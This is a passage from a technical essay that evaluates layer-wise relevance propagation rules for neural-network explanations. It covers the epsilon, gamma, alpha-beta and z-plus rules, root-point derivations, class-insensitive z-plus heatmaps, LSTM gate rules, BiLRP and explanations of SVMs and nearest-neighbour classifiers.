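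The epsilon result is also odd because the search could set $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily close to 0, so the rule should have done about as well as LRP-0 on faithfulness, but it did worse. Perhaps the settings fitted the 64 tuning images too closely, or the two programs differed in some detail. Either way, 0.058 is probably not the best the rule can do. The upper limit of 1 may also have restricted the search. In a layer where neurons typically output 50, even $\varepsilon = 1$ absorbs only 2% of a typical neuron's relevance. Zhang and colleagues found that the epsilon heatmaps looked alike whichever score they optimized. They credit the rule's inherent stability, but a range too narrow for some layers would also make them look alike.

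Whether the success of alpha-beta counts against the root-point account depends on which values of $\alpha$ were selected, and the paper does not report them. The range included $\alpha = 1$, which is the z-plus rule and the only setting whose root always stays in the domain of a bias-free hidden layer. The account predicted the result if the search for faithfulness selected that value, but failed if it selected 2 or 5. The heatmaps tuned for sparseness show strong negative relevance along the edges of objects, which z-plus cannot produce in the hidden layers when the class score is positive. That search therefore probably selected $\alpha > 1$ in some layers, though negative pixel values or negative class scores could also explain those edges.

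Zhang and colleagues also let the optimizer pick a different rule for each layer, but this did not consistently beat a single rule with tuned values. They found the larger search computationally demanding and hard to run, so the result is weak evidence against the 2019 chapter's layer-by-layer advice, though they note that nobody had rigorously validated that advice.

Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier searches, by Pahde and others (2023) and by Achtibat and others (2024), who adapted LRP to transformers as AttnLRP. Both used a grid search, which tries every combination from a fixed list of values, and scored the results with similar metrics. According to Zhang and colleagues, both searches improved the heatmaps significantly, though such experiments often cover only one type of rule and a short list of values. So there was good evidence that tuning helps before anyone used an evolutionary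 search.

### Graphs with known answers

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic data with a planted signal. Each example is a graph of 8 to 12 nodes, and each node carries one number, mostly random noise around zero. In half the graphs, the numbers of certain signal nodes are shifted upward, and in the other half downward. A network with three graph-convolution layers, in which every node adds up the values of its neighbours, had to tell the two halves apart. A good heatmap assigns its relevance to the signal nodes.

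They planted four kinds of signal, modelled on how genes interact. A hub is a central node with its neighbours, a pathway is a connected group of five nodes, a cascade is a chain of five whose signal grows along the way, and a needle is a single node. For each kind they trained a network on 300 graphs, less those held out for validation and testing, and applied four LRP rules to the same trained network. The table gives the fraction of absolute relevance on the signal nodes:

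| Signal | Epsilon | Gamma | Alpha-beta | Z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Pathway | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Cascade | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Needle | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

For comparison, spreading relevance evenly would give 0.42 for the pathway and the cascade, and 0.13 for the needle. On the first three signals, the node with the most relevance was always a signal node under epsilon and gamma, but only about 60% of the time under alpha-beta and z-plus.

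The choice of rule clearly matters here, and z-plus comes last on the first three signals, which contradicts the closeness prediction. Part of the reason may be that z-plus assumes nonnegative inputs, while the node values can be negative. The program of Higgins and colleagues replaces negative inputs with zero under the z-plus rule, so in graphs with a downward signal, the signal nodes receive no relevance at the first layer. A rule that finds every upward signal and misses every downward one would be right about half the time, which is close to the observed 60%. They do not report results for upward and downward signals separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

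If it is correct, the domain criterion predicted a failure. But the criterion also counts against using the gamma rule at the first layer, and gamma did best. A small $\gamma$ does little harm with negative inputs, but Higgins and colleagues give no values for $\gamma$, $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$, so the comparison cannot show which values are best.

The experiment also does not show that gamma is better than epsilon. Gamma scores 0.01 to 0.02 higher on the first three signals. In another experiment in the same paper, which compares epsilon with methods outside LRP, epsilon scored 0.92 on the hub, 0.72 on the pathway and 0.77 on the cascade. Epsilon's scores on the same kinds of data differed by up to 0.17 between experiments, far more than gamma's lead.

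How much relevance LRP puts on the needle depends heavily on the network. Higgins and colleagues conclude that no LRP rule reliably finds such a sparse signal, but the network in that comparison classified only 80% of the test graphs correctly. If a network has partly missed the signal, an accurate heatmap should not highlight the signal alone. In the other experiment, the network made no errors, and the epsilon rule put 0.65 of its relevance on the needle, compared with 0.16.

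### A physical yardstick for the Lorenz system

The network in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* has three hidden layers and forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system 0.25 time units ahead with almost perfect accuracy ($R^2 = 0.9999$). Because the equations determine the system completely, one can use them to calculate the slope of each future variable with respect to each present one without using the network. Multiplying these slopes by the current state gives a reference explanation for methods that work like gradient times input, and the study counts LRP as one of these methods.

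The comparison covers the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at every layer and two variants that use the gamma rule or z-plus at the penultimate layer only. Over 500 states of the system, the epsilon and gamma heatmaps had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, and the z-plus heatmaps had a correlation of 0.68. When the signs were ignored, these correlations were 0.90 and 0.50. The sizes of the scores had correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 with the physical reference matched to each method, for every attribution method except z-plus.

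Changing one layer to z-plus was therefore enough to alter the explanation considerably. The inputs to that layer are ReLU activations, so z-plus's domain assumption holds, and a violated assumption cannot explain the result as it could in the graph experiment. The closeness of the reference point to the data again predicts the wrong ranking of the rules. However, the benchmark, state times slope, favours rules that resemble LRP-0, because it is the physical counterpart of gradient times input, whose implicit reference is zero. A rule with a reference point nearer to the data would score lower even if its explanation were more useful.

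Weather and climate depend on a balance between opposing processes, such as forcing and dissipation, and a heatmap can misrepresent that balance if the rule amplifies positive contributions. In the Lorenz maps, both gamma and z-plus shifted importance toward the lower parts of the system's two lobes, where $z$ is below 20. The paper recommends against z-plus for quantities that can be positive or negative, but accepts that rules favouring positive contributions may suit a search for the drivers of a heatwave or heavy rainfall. It considers z-plus a natural choice for a network by Hilburn and others (2020) that estimates radar reflectivity, because that output cannot be negative and its extremes matter most.

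The scientific goal therefore decides the rule. This fits the reading of $\gamma$ as a discount on counter-evidence, since a forecaster studying a balance wants no discount and one studying an extreme may want a large one. The root point plays no part in that choice, although *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes the root behind each rule and notes that choosing a rule implicitly chooses a reference. The paper still calls for a theoretical basis for choosing rules in regression.

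### Why z-plus heatmaps ignore the class

The strongest evidence against z-plus, and so against a very large $\gamma$ in every layer, comes from an older paper, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020). It compared two z-plus heatmaps for the same image on VGG-16, one for the class "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel", and found them practically identical.

The cause is that rules whose messages are all positive average the relevance repeatedly. After enough layers, the relevances at the top affect only the heatmap's total. Most programs rescale a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the total as well.

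Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. In their simulations, the convergence was exponentially fast. The pattern that survives still depends on the image through the activations, so different images get different and often plausible heatmaps, which makes the failure easy to miss. It is also easy to miss because the standard test images mostly show a single object, so users rarely ask about a second class.

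The theorem does not establish whether the finite number of layers in a real network is enough. Sixt and colleagues tested this with 200 images on each of three networks: VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50, and a six-layer network for small photographs. They replaced the relevance at the top with two random vectors, propagated each downward, and computed the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means that the starting vector no longer affects the pattern. For z-plus, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

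Two further tests supported this finding. The first compared heatmaps for a random class with heatmaps for the correct class. The z-plus heatmaps scored close to 1 on a standard index of image similarity, while methods that did not converge scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The second test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The z-plus heatmaps stayed similar even after the random weights had reached the convolutional layers.

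An experiment with DeepLIFT supports the explanation. DeepLIFT is a related method that propagates differences from a reference input, and positive and negative relevance can affect each other during propagation. The original method did not converge, but it did when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction and changed nothing else.

Some negative relevance is not enough to prevent convergence, however. Alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ also converged. With $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Larger values prevented convergence but made the heatmaps noisy. LRP-0 did not converge on any of the networks, as expected of a rule that reproduces gradient times input.

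They did not test the gamma rule, but the alpha-beta result suggests what would happen. In a bias-free neuron, the gamma rule sends negative relevance of total size

$$\frac{N}{(1 + \gamma) P - N}\, R_k$$

and alpha-beta with $\beta = 1$ sends exactly $R_k$. For $\gamma \geq 1$, the gamma amount is always smaller, because an active neuron has $N < P$. At $\gamma = 0.25$ it is larger only if $N$ exceeds 62.5% of $P$. So a user who applies $\gamma = 1$ in every layer of a deep network propagates less negative relevance at each neuron than a rule that lost the class. The amount is not the only thing that matters, since the gamma rule adapts to each neuron and alpha-beta does not, but without a test it would be unwise to trust such heatmaps to distinguish classes.

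This result is awkward for the root-point account. Z-plus has a root inside the domain of every bias-free hidden layer, and that root is closer to the data than those of LRP-0 or gamma. Yet z-plus fails a basic requirement that LRP-0 meets, even though LRP-0 has the farthest root. Distance from the data is measured separately for each neuron, whereas information about the class is lost in the product of many layers.

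### Replies and repairs

One repair, proposed by Kohlbrenner and others, uses LRP-0 in the dense layers and z-plus in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested it, along with a variant that used the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the heatmaps only region by region, and the cosines showed that convergence began at the layer where LRP switched to alpha-beta.

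On ResNet-50, the combination helped less. The network averages each feature over the whole image before its single dense layer, so LRP-0 passes the same gradient to every location. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few convolutions can mix information from the entire image. A combination that works on one architecture can therefore fail on another with the same input domains.

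A second repair, used by Gu and others (2018), subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the class of interest. This removes the shared part and leaves any small difference, but Sixt and colleagues object that the underlying convergence is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues similarly subtract the average heatmap over all classes before showing that their tuned alpha-beta rule can distinguish a wine bottle from a French loaf. The resulting heatmaps show that some class information survives, but not how much of the original heatmap depended on the class.

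None of their three scores directly tests for this failure. A heatmap that hardly responds to anything also hardly responds to noise, so this failure can somewhat improve the average sensitivity score. The tuned alpha-beta rule could therefore have low sensitivity because its explanation is robust or because its explanation no longer reflects the upper layers. Running the tuned rule for a random class, without the subtraction, would help distinguish these two cases.

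Randomizing the weights at the top of a network does not change the activations in lower layers. Every LRP message contains such an activation, so the outline of the object can persist in the heatmap however well the rule treats the top layers. High similarity after randomization is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. This objection does not apply to the test with a random class, which leaves all the weights unchanged, or to the test with random relevance vectors. The z-plus rule fails both of these tests.

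In reply to Sixt and colleagues, Arras and others (2022) tested explanations against ground truth, using questions about pictures of simple solids. Each question determines which objects matter, so one can check whether the relevance falls on them. Arras and others claimed that DTD explanations do not suffer from the problem Sixt and colleagues had reported. When Sixt and Landgraf tried to reproduce this study, they found 1000 cases in which the z-plus heatmaps for right and wrong answers matched.

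Both results can be true. Suppose a question asks for the colour of the small cube. A heatmap that highlights the cube gets a perfect score for location, whether it is supposed to explain the answer "red" or "blue". Z-plus can therefore show which object the network used without showing why it chose one colour over another. That is enough for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention heatmaps of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features predict the disease and the images contain little conflicting evidence.

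### Predicting a setting from a root point

The choice of rule mattered in these experiments, but the best rule differed between them. On VGG-16, the tuned alpha-beta rule scored far above epsilon for faithfulness but below it for sparseness. On the graphs, epsilon was better than alpha-beta at locating every signal except the needle. The networks, data and metrics all differed, so these results cannot show which difference reversed the ranking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that evaluations in the wider field have also reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, even on the same benchmarks.

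None of these studies predicted the best setting from a property of the root point. Zhang and colleagues relied on the optimizer, Higgins and colleagues compared fixed rules, and the Lorenz study interpreted the rules through their roots but did not use the roots to derive a setting.

Such a prediction is possible, at least in part. For alpha-beta without biases, the root is inside the domain if $\beta P \leq \alpha N$. Since $\alpha = 1 + \beta$, this is the same as

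$$\beta \leq \frac{N}{P - N} = \frac{N}{a_k}$$

The condition allows $\beta$ up to 0.5 in the example neuron, where $P = 3$ and $N = 1$, and up to 29 in a neuron with $P = 3$ and $N = 2.9$. No $\beta$ above 0 satisfies the condition in every neuron, but if it is treated as a matter of degree, it predicts that the best $\alpha$ is higher in layers where contributions nearly cancel. One can identify those layers from the activations before looking at a heatmap. The 16 tuned values of $\alpha$ for VGG-16 could test this prediction, but the paper does not list them.

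For the gamma rule with the bias left out of the denominator, the domain condition gives a lower limit instead. A neuron with a positive bias smaller than $N$ needs

$$\gamma \geq \frac{b_k}{N - b_k}$$

to keep its root inside the domain. Networks with larger positive biases should therefore do better with a larger $\gamma$, if admissible roots really improve explanations. A test would compare this limit with the $\gamma$ that a search finds best, layer by layer, and would have to include a check that the heatmap still changes with the class.

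## Has starting from a root point produced new rules?

Bach and colleagues published the epsilon rule in 2015, and *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* gave its reference point four years later. For several other rules, the order is reversed or unclear, so the Taylor account may have done more than redescribe rules that people had found in other ways.

### Two rules for input layers

Samek and colleagues describe the w-squared rule for unrestricted inputs and the z-B rule for pixels as "originally derived" from DTD. The w-squared rule resembles older measures of an input's importance, which, according to Montavon and colleagues, used the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. The z-B formula contains the limits of the pixel values and would be hard to guess without searching for a root point inside those limits.

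A small example shows how the pixel limits affect the messages. Pixel values run from −0.5 (black) to 1.5 (white), as in the digit experiments of 2015, and a first-layer neuron without a bias has the weights 1 and −1. Its first pixel is white and its second is black, so the contributions are 1.5 and 0.5 and the output is 2. For a relevance of 2, LRP-0 gives the messages (1.5, 0.5). The z-B search darkens the first pixel and lightens the second until it reaches the hinge at (0.5, 0.5), where both are mid-grey, which gives the messages (1, 1).

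Recoding the same image so that black is 0 and white is 2 leaves the neuron's output at 2 but changes the LRP-0 messages to (2, 0). The z-B messages remain (1, 1), because the formula uses only the differences between each pixel and its limits, and the limits shift with the pixels. Kindermans and colleagues used a shift of this kind to make a cat appear in a heatmap. Such a shift would not change a z-B heatmap if the user shifted the limits too.

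But the black pixel then gets as much relevance as the white one, only because it is not white. This could highlight the background of an image. In the digit experiments, however, Montavon and colleagues found that the z-B heatmaps were blurred but complete and well aligned with the digits, while the w-squared heatmaps were blurred and slightly misaligned.

### The z-plus and gamma rules

The z-plus rule is harder to classify as new or old, because the alpha-beta family already contained it when Montavon and colleagues derived it from a root search. In their 2017 tutorial, they instead start from the rule, show that it is a Taylor expansion, and remark that the segment they search "incidentally guarantees" non-negative root points and non-negative relevance.

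It is unknown whether the gamma rule's formula or its search line came first. Samek and colleagues credit both to the same 2019 chapter without giving the order. They don't include gamma in their examples of rules designed from DTD, but they give only two examples, so the omission is weak evidence. Either order is plausible. Someone could have started from the z-plus search and let the inhibiting inputs shrink a little too, or started from the LRP-0 formula and enlarged the positive weights.

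### A gate that receives nothing

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one element at a time, such as a sentence word by word, and carries information forward in memory cells. Gates control these cells. A gate is a neuron whose output, between 0 and 1, is multiplied by a signal, so an output near 0 blocks the signal and an output near 1 lets it through. The LRP rules described so far divide relevance among the terms of a weighted sum, so none of them covers this product.

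In 2017, Arras and others proposed giving all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argued that gates regulate the flow of information and carry none themselves. Two years later, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, added a Taylor derivation. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the totals of the gate and the signal neuron before their activation functions. The relevance model for the product is

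$$\hat R_p(z_g, z_s) = \mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\, \tanh(z_s)\, c_p$$

The sigmoid function, sigm, has values between 0 and 1 and never reaches either. The function tanh has values between −1 and 1 and is zero only at zero. The product is therefore zero only where $z_s = 0$, and the nearest root leaves the gate as it is: $(\tilde z_g, \tilde z_s) = (z_g, 0)$. The first-order terms for the gate and the signal are

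$$R_g = \mathrm{sigm}'(\tilde z_g)\, \tanh(\tilde z_s)\, c_p\, (z_g - \tilde z_g), \qquad R_s = \mathrm{sigm}(\tilde z_g)\, \tanh'(\tilde z_s)\, c_p\, (z_s - \tilde z_s)$$

The gate's term is zero for two reasons. The nearest root has the same gate value, so the distance $z_g - \tilde z_g$ is zero. In addition, $\tanh(\tilde z_s)$ is zero at every root, so no choice of root gives the gate any first-order relevance.

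This result excludes more rules than the root condition does for a ReLU neuron, where almost any rule that conserves relevance is an expansion at some root. Arras and colleagues list three rival product rules, which split the relevance in proportion to $z_g$ and $z_s$, in proportion to their absolute values, or equally. All three generally give the gate some relevance, so none is an expansion at a root.

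At the nearest root, the signal's term is $\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\, z_s\, c_p$, but the relevance to distribute contains $\tanh(z_s)$ instead of $z_s$. The term is about 1% too large at $z_s = 0.2$, 31% too large at $z_s = 1$, and more than twice the relevance at $z_s = 2$. The rule gives the signal exactly $R_p$, so it is no longer the first-order expansion when tanh saturates. Samek and colleagues point out that every higher-order term involving the gate vanishes at this root, so the error depends on the signal alone. It is therefore reasonable to assign the error to the signal too. If the network uses a ReLU for the signal instead of tanh, there is no error.

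The result also depends on which variables one expands in. Suppose we expand in the outputs of the two neurons instead of their totals, and the gate is 0.3 and the signal 0.9. The product is zero if either output is zero, so the nearest root is now the one where the gate is zero. Expanding there gives the gate all the relevance and the signal none. The only reason to exclude this root is that a sigmoid reaches zero only in the limit. The 2019 derivation expands in the totals, and that choice leads to the 2017 rule.

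The signal-takes-all rule performs well. Arras and colleagues tested it on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They took 1849 sentences of at least ten words and deleted up to five words from each. In sentences the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the most relevance for the true class first, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the words with the least relevance first, which should raise it. On the correctly classified sentences, the rule matched the best methods, including occlusion, which blanks out one word at a time and records the change in output. Occlusion did better on the misclassified sentences. The three rival product rules did barely better than random deletion in either test. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) also found this 2017 rule consistently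 better than other product rules on standard LSTMs.

The root condition therefore separates a good product rule from bad ones, but the good rule came two years before its root appeared in print. The derivation did add a warning, absent from the argument about the gate's role, that the product has no root at any finite input in LSTM variants that use a sigmoid for the signal too. Arras and colleagues suggest a different rule for such networks, and Samek and colleagues confirm that other product rules can do better on modified LSTMs.

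The same calculation applies to transformers, and so to methods such as AttnLRP. An attention layer multiplies values by softmax weights, which are never zero, so a single such product has a root only where the value is zero. Expanding the product there assigns no relevance to the attention weight. A rule meant to show why the network attended to one word more than another therefore cannot expand each product at a root.

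### Pairs of inputs and two hinges

In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) chose a reference point first and derived a rule from it. They wanted to explain why a network rates two inputs as similar. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. An eye in one photograph raises this score only if something in the other photograph matches it, so the explanation should assign relevance to pairs of features. This requires a second-order Taylor expansion, which also includes products of two features' distances from the reference point.

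Let neuron $k$ process the first input and neuron $k'$ the second. The relevance model for the pair is $a_k a_{k'} c_{kk'}$, with $c_{kk'}$ held constant. Eberle and colleagues shrink the activations below each neuron along the direction of the gamma rule, by a distance $t$ for the first input and $t'$ for the second. Varying $t$ and $t'$ traces out a plane, and the reference point is where this plane meets the hinges of both neurons.

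The zero-order term vanishes there because both neurons are off. The first-order term for an input $j$ of neuron $k$ is its distance times its slope times the output of neuron $k'$, which is zero. The same holds with the two neurons exchanged. Only the interaction terms remain:

$$(a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_{jk}\, (a_{j'} - \tilde a_{j'})\, w_{j'k'}\, c_{kk'}$$

Inserting the gamma direction turns them into a rule for pairs, which Eberle and colleagues call BiLRP:

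$$R_{jj' \leftarrow kk'} = \frac{a_j\, \rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_i a_i\, \rho(w_{ik})} \cdot \frac{a_{j'}\, \rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\, \rho(w_{i'k'})}\, R_{kk'}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma w^+$$

Suppose both branches contain the example neuron with weights (1, 1, −1). Its activations are (2, 1, 1) for the first input and (1, 1, 1) for the second, so its outputs are 2 and 1, and the pair has a relevance of 2 if $c_{kk'} = 1$. With $\gamma = 1$, the search ends at (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) in the first branch and (0.33, 0.33, 0.67) in the second. The pairs receive:

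| | Second branch, input 1 | Second branch, input 2 | Second branch, input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First branch, input 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 | −0.53 |
| First branch, input 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| First branch, input 3 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0.13 |

The nine values add up to 2. The pair in the bottom right corner has positive relevance, even though raising either activation would lower the score, because the product of two negative factors is positive. At $\gamma = 0$ this pair would receive 1, half the total, so $\gamma$ suppresses an artefact that exists only in the second-order case.

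The pair's relevance is zero whenever one of the neurons is off, so the crossing of the two hinges is not the nearest root. In the example, the search reaches a root at a distance of 1 by changing only the second input, while the crossing is at a distance of 2.09. But an expansion at the nearer point gives all the relevance to single features of the second input and none to pairs. Eberle and colleagues wanted an explanation in terms of pairs, so they needed the farther point.

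BiLRP is a new rule, but it is closer to LRP-gamma than one might expect from its derivation, since its formula is a product of two ordinary gamma fractions. Eberle and colleagues prove that one can run LRP-gamma separately for each entry of the two lists, multiply the resulting heatmaps pair by pair, and add up the products. This also saves computation, because the program doesn't have to store a relevance for every pair of neurons in a layer. Someone could have thought of multiplying heatmaps without using a root point. Eberle and colleagues note that other explanation methods would fit into the same scheme, but without the Taylor interpretation.

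They tested the rule on a task with a known answer, training a network to count the matches between two six-digit sequences. A correct explanation connects the matching digits. With $\gamma = 0$, where BiLRP reduces to multiplying second derivatives by the inputs, the explanation contained spurious negative connections. With $\gamma = 0.09$, these shrank considerably and the explanation agreed better with the known answer. The best value was small but not zero, which also contradicts the idea that closer roots give better explanations. At $\gamma = 0.09$, the gamma root of the example neuron is only 12% of the way from the origin to the z-plus root.

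### A reference point with a dial

In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) extended the method beyond neural networks. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns a data point to the most common class among its $k$ closest training examples. A support vector machine (SVM), in the version they study, weighs selected training examples by their similarity to the data point. Neither classifier has layers to pass relevance through, so Bley and colleagues rewrote each as a neural network with exactly the same decision boundary.

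The first layer of such a network compares a training example $u_i$ from one class with an example $u_j$ from the other:

$$z_{ij} = (x - m_{ij}) \cdot w_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_i + u_j), \quad w_{ij} = 2(u_i - u_j)$$

The result is positive if $x$ is closer to $u_i$ than to the other example. For the SVM there is also a constant. Higher layers combine these comparisons, and the relevance model treats each comparison's weight in the outcome as constant. Bley and colleagues place the reference point at $\eta\, m_{ij}$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which is on the segment between the origin and the midpoint $m_{ij}$ of the two examples.

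For instance, let $u_i = (3, 1)$, $u_j = (1, 2)$ and $x = (3, 2)$, so that $z_{ij} = 3$. Leaving the constant weight aside, the two features receive:

| η | Reference point | Messages | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (12, −4) | 8 |
| 0.8 | (1.6, 1.2) | (5.6, −1.6) | 4 |
| 1 | (2, 1.5) | (4, −1) | 3 |

The comparison has no hinge, so the expansion is exact at every point. Only the midpoint is a root, and only $\eta = 1$ conserves the relevance. Bley and colleagues recommend $\eta = 0.8$ for nearest-neighbour classifiers, rather than the $\eta = 1$ that the root condition would require. For the SVM, they set $\eta$ to $0.4 \log_{10} s + 0.4$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where the kernel parameter $s$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This gives $\eta = 0.4$ for $s = 1$ and $\eta = 0.8$ for $s = 10$.

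Bley and colleagues based these recommendations on an experiment. They generated 130 artificial datasets, selected five for each value of $s$ or $k$, and used pixel-flipping to measure how well different values of $\eta$ worked. Almost linear SVMs did best at $\eta = 0$, and strongly nonlinear ones did best at larger values. The Taylor expansion gave a family of rules with one free parameter, and they used these measurements to choose its value.

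They then tested the recommended settings on 11 real datasets. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the new method beat occlusion and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, on nine of them. For SVMs, it ranked first or second among six methods on eight of the 11. SHAP used only ten random sequences of feature removals, so more computation might narrow the gap. They also used pixel-flipping both to choose the settings and to judge them, although on different data.

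Bley and colleagues found that applying gradient times input to the rewritten network instead of the original SVM improved the scores on every dataset. With their recommended pooling setting, gradient times input on the rewritten network is the same as their own rule at $\eta = 0$. Changing $\eta$ from 0 to the recommended value changes only the reference point, and it improved the scores further, most of all for strongly nonlinear SVMs. This is better evidence that the reference point matters than any comparison between LRP rules on a neural network, where the formulas differ in other ways too.

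### Useful rules and correct explanations

Three working rules for three kinds of problem suggest that looking for a reference point is a productive way to design rules, but this doesn't show that the resulting explanations are correct. The z-plus rule also came from such a search, and its heatmaps barely change with the class being explained.

A stronger test is to derive a prediction from an explanation and check it by other means. Eberle and colleagues did this with VGG-16, using BiLRP to explain why the network's features rated pairs of faces as similar. At layer 31, the relevance was concentrated on a few facial features such as the eyes or the nose, while at layer 17 it covered more of the face. They suspected that layer 31 had discarded details needed for recognizing people, so they trained a separate classifier on each layer's features. On one set of faces, accuracy was 62% with layer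 17 and 19% with layer 31. On another, it was 92% with layer 17 and 75% with layer 31.

The prediction was right, and the classifiers did not depend on LRP. But Eberle and colleagues do not show whether the simpler method with $\gamma = 0$ would have raised the same suspicion, so the test supports explaining similarity by pairs more than the gamma direction. They also set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in the lower layers of VGG-16 and reduced it in steps to 0 at the top. These values do not follow from the expansion.

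Some explanations are plausible but lack such a check. Bley and colleagues explained an SVM that predicts the quality of white wines from chemical measurements. In wines with little chloride, a moderate amount of sugar counted in the wine's favour, while in wines with a lot of chloride, more sugar counted against it. They suggest that sugar may make a salty wine taste saltier. This would explain the tasters' ratings, but it does not show that the heatmaps describe the SVM correctly. The SVM had $s = 0.2$, for which their formula gives $\eta = 0.12$, and they do not report whether the pattern holds at other values of $\eta$.
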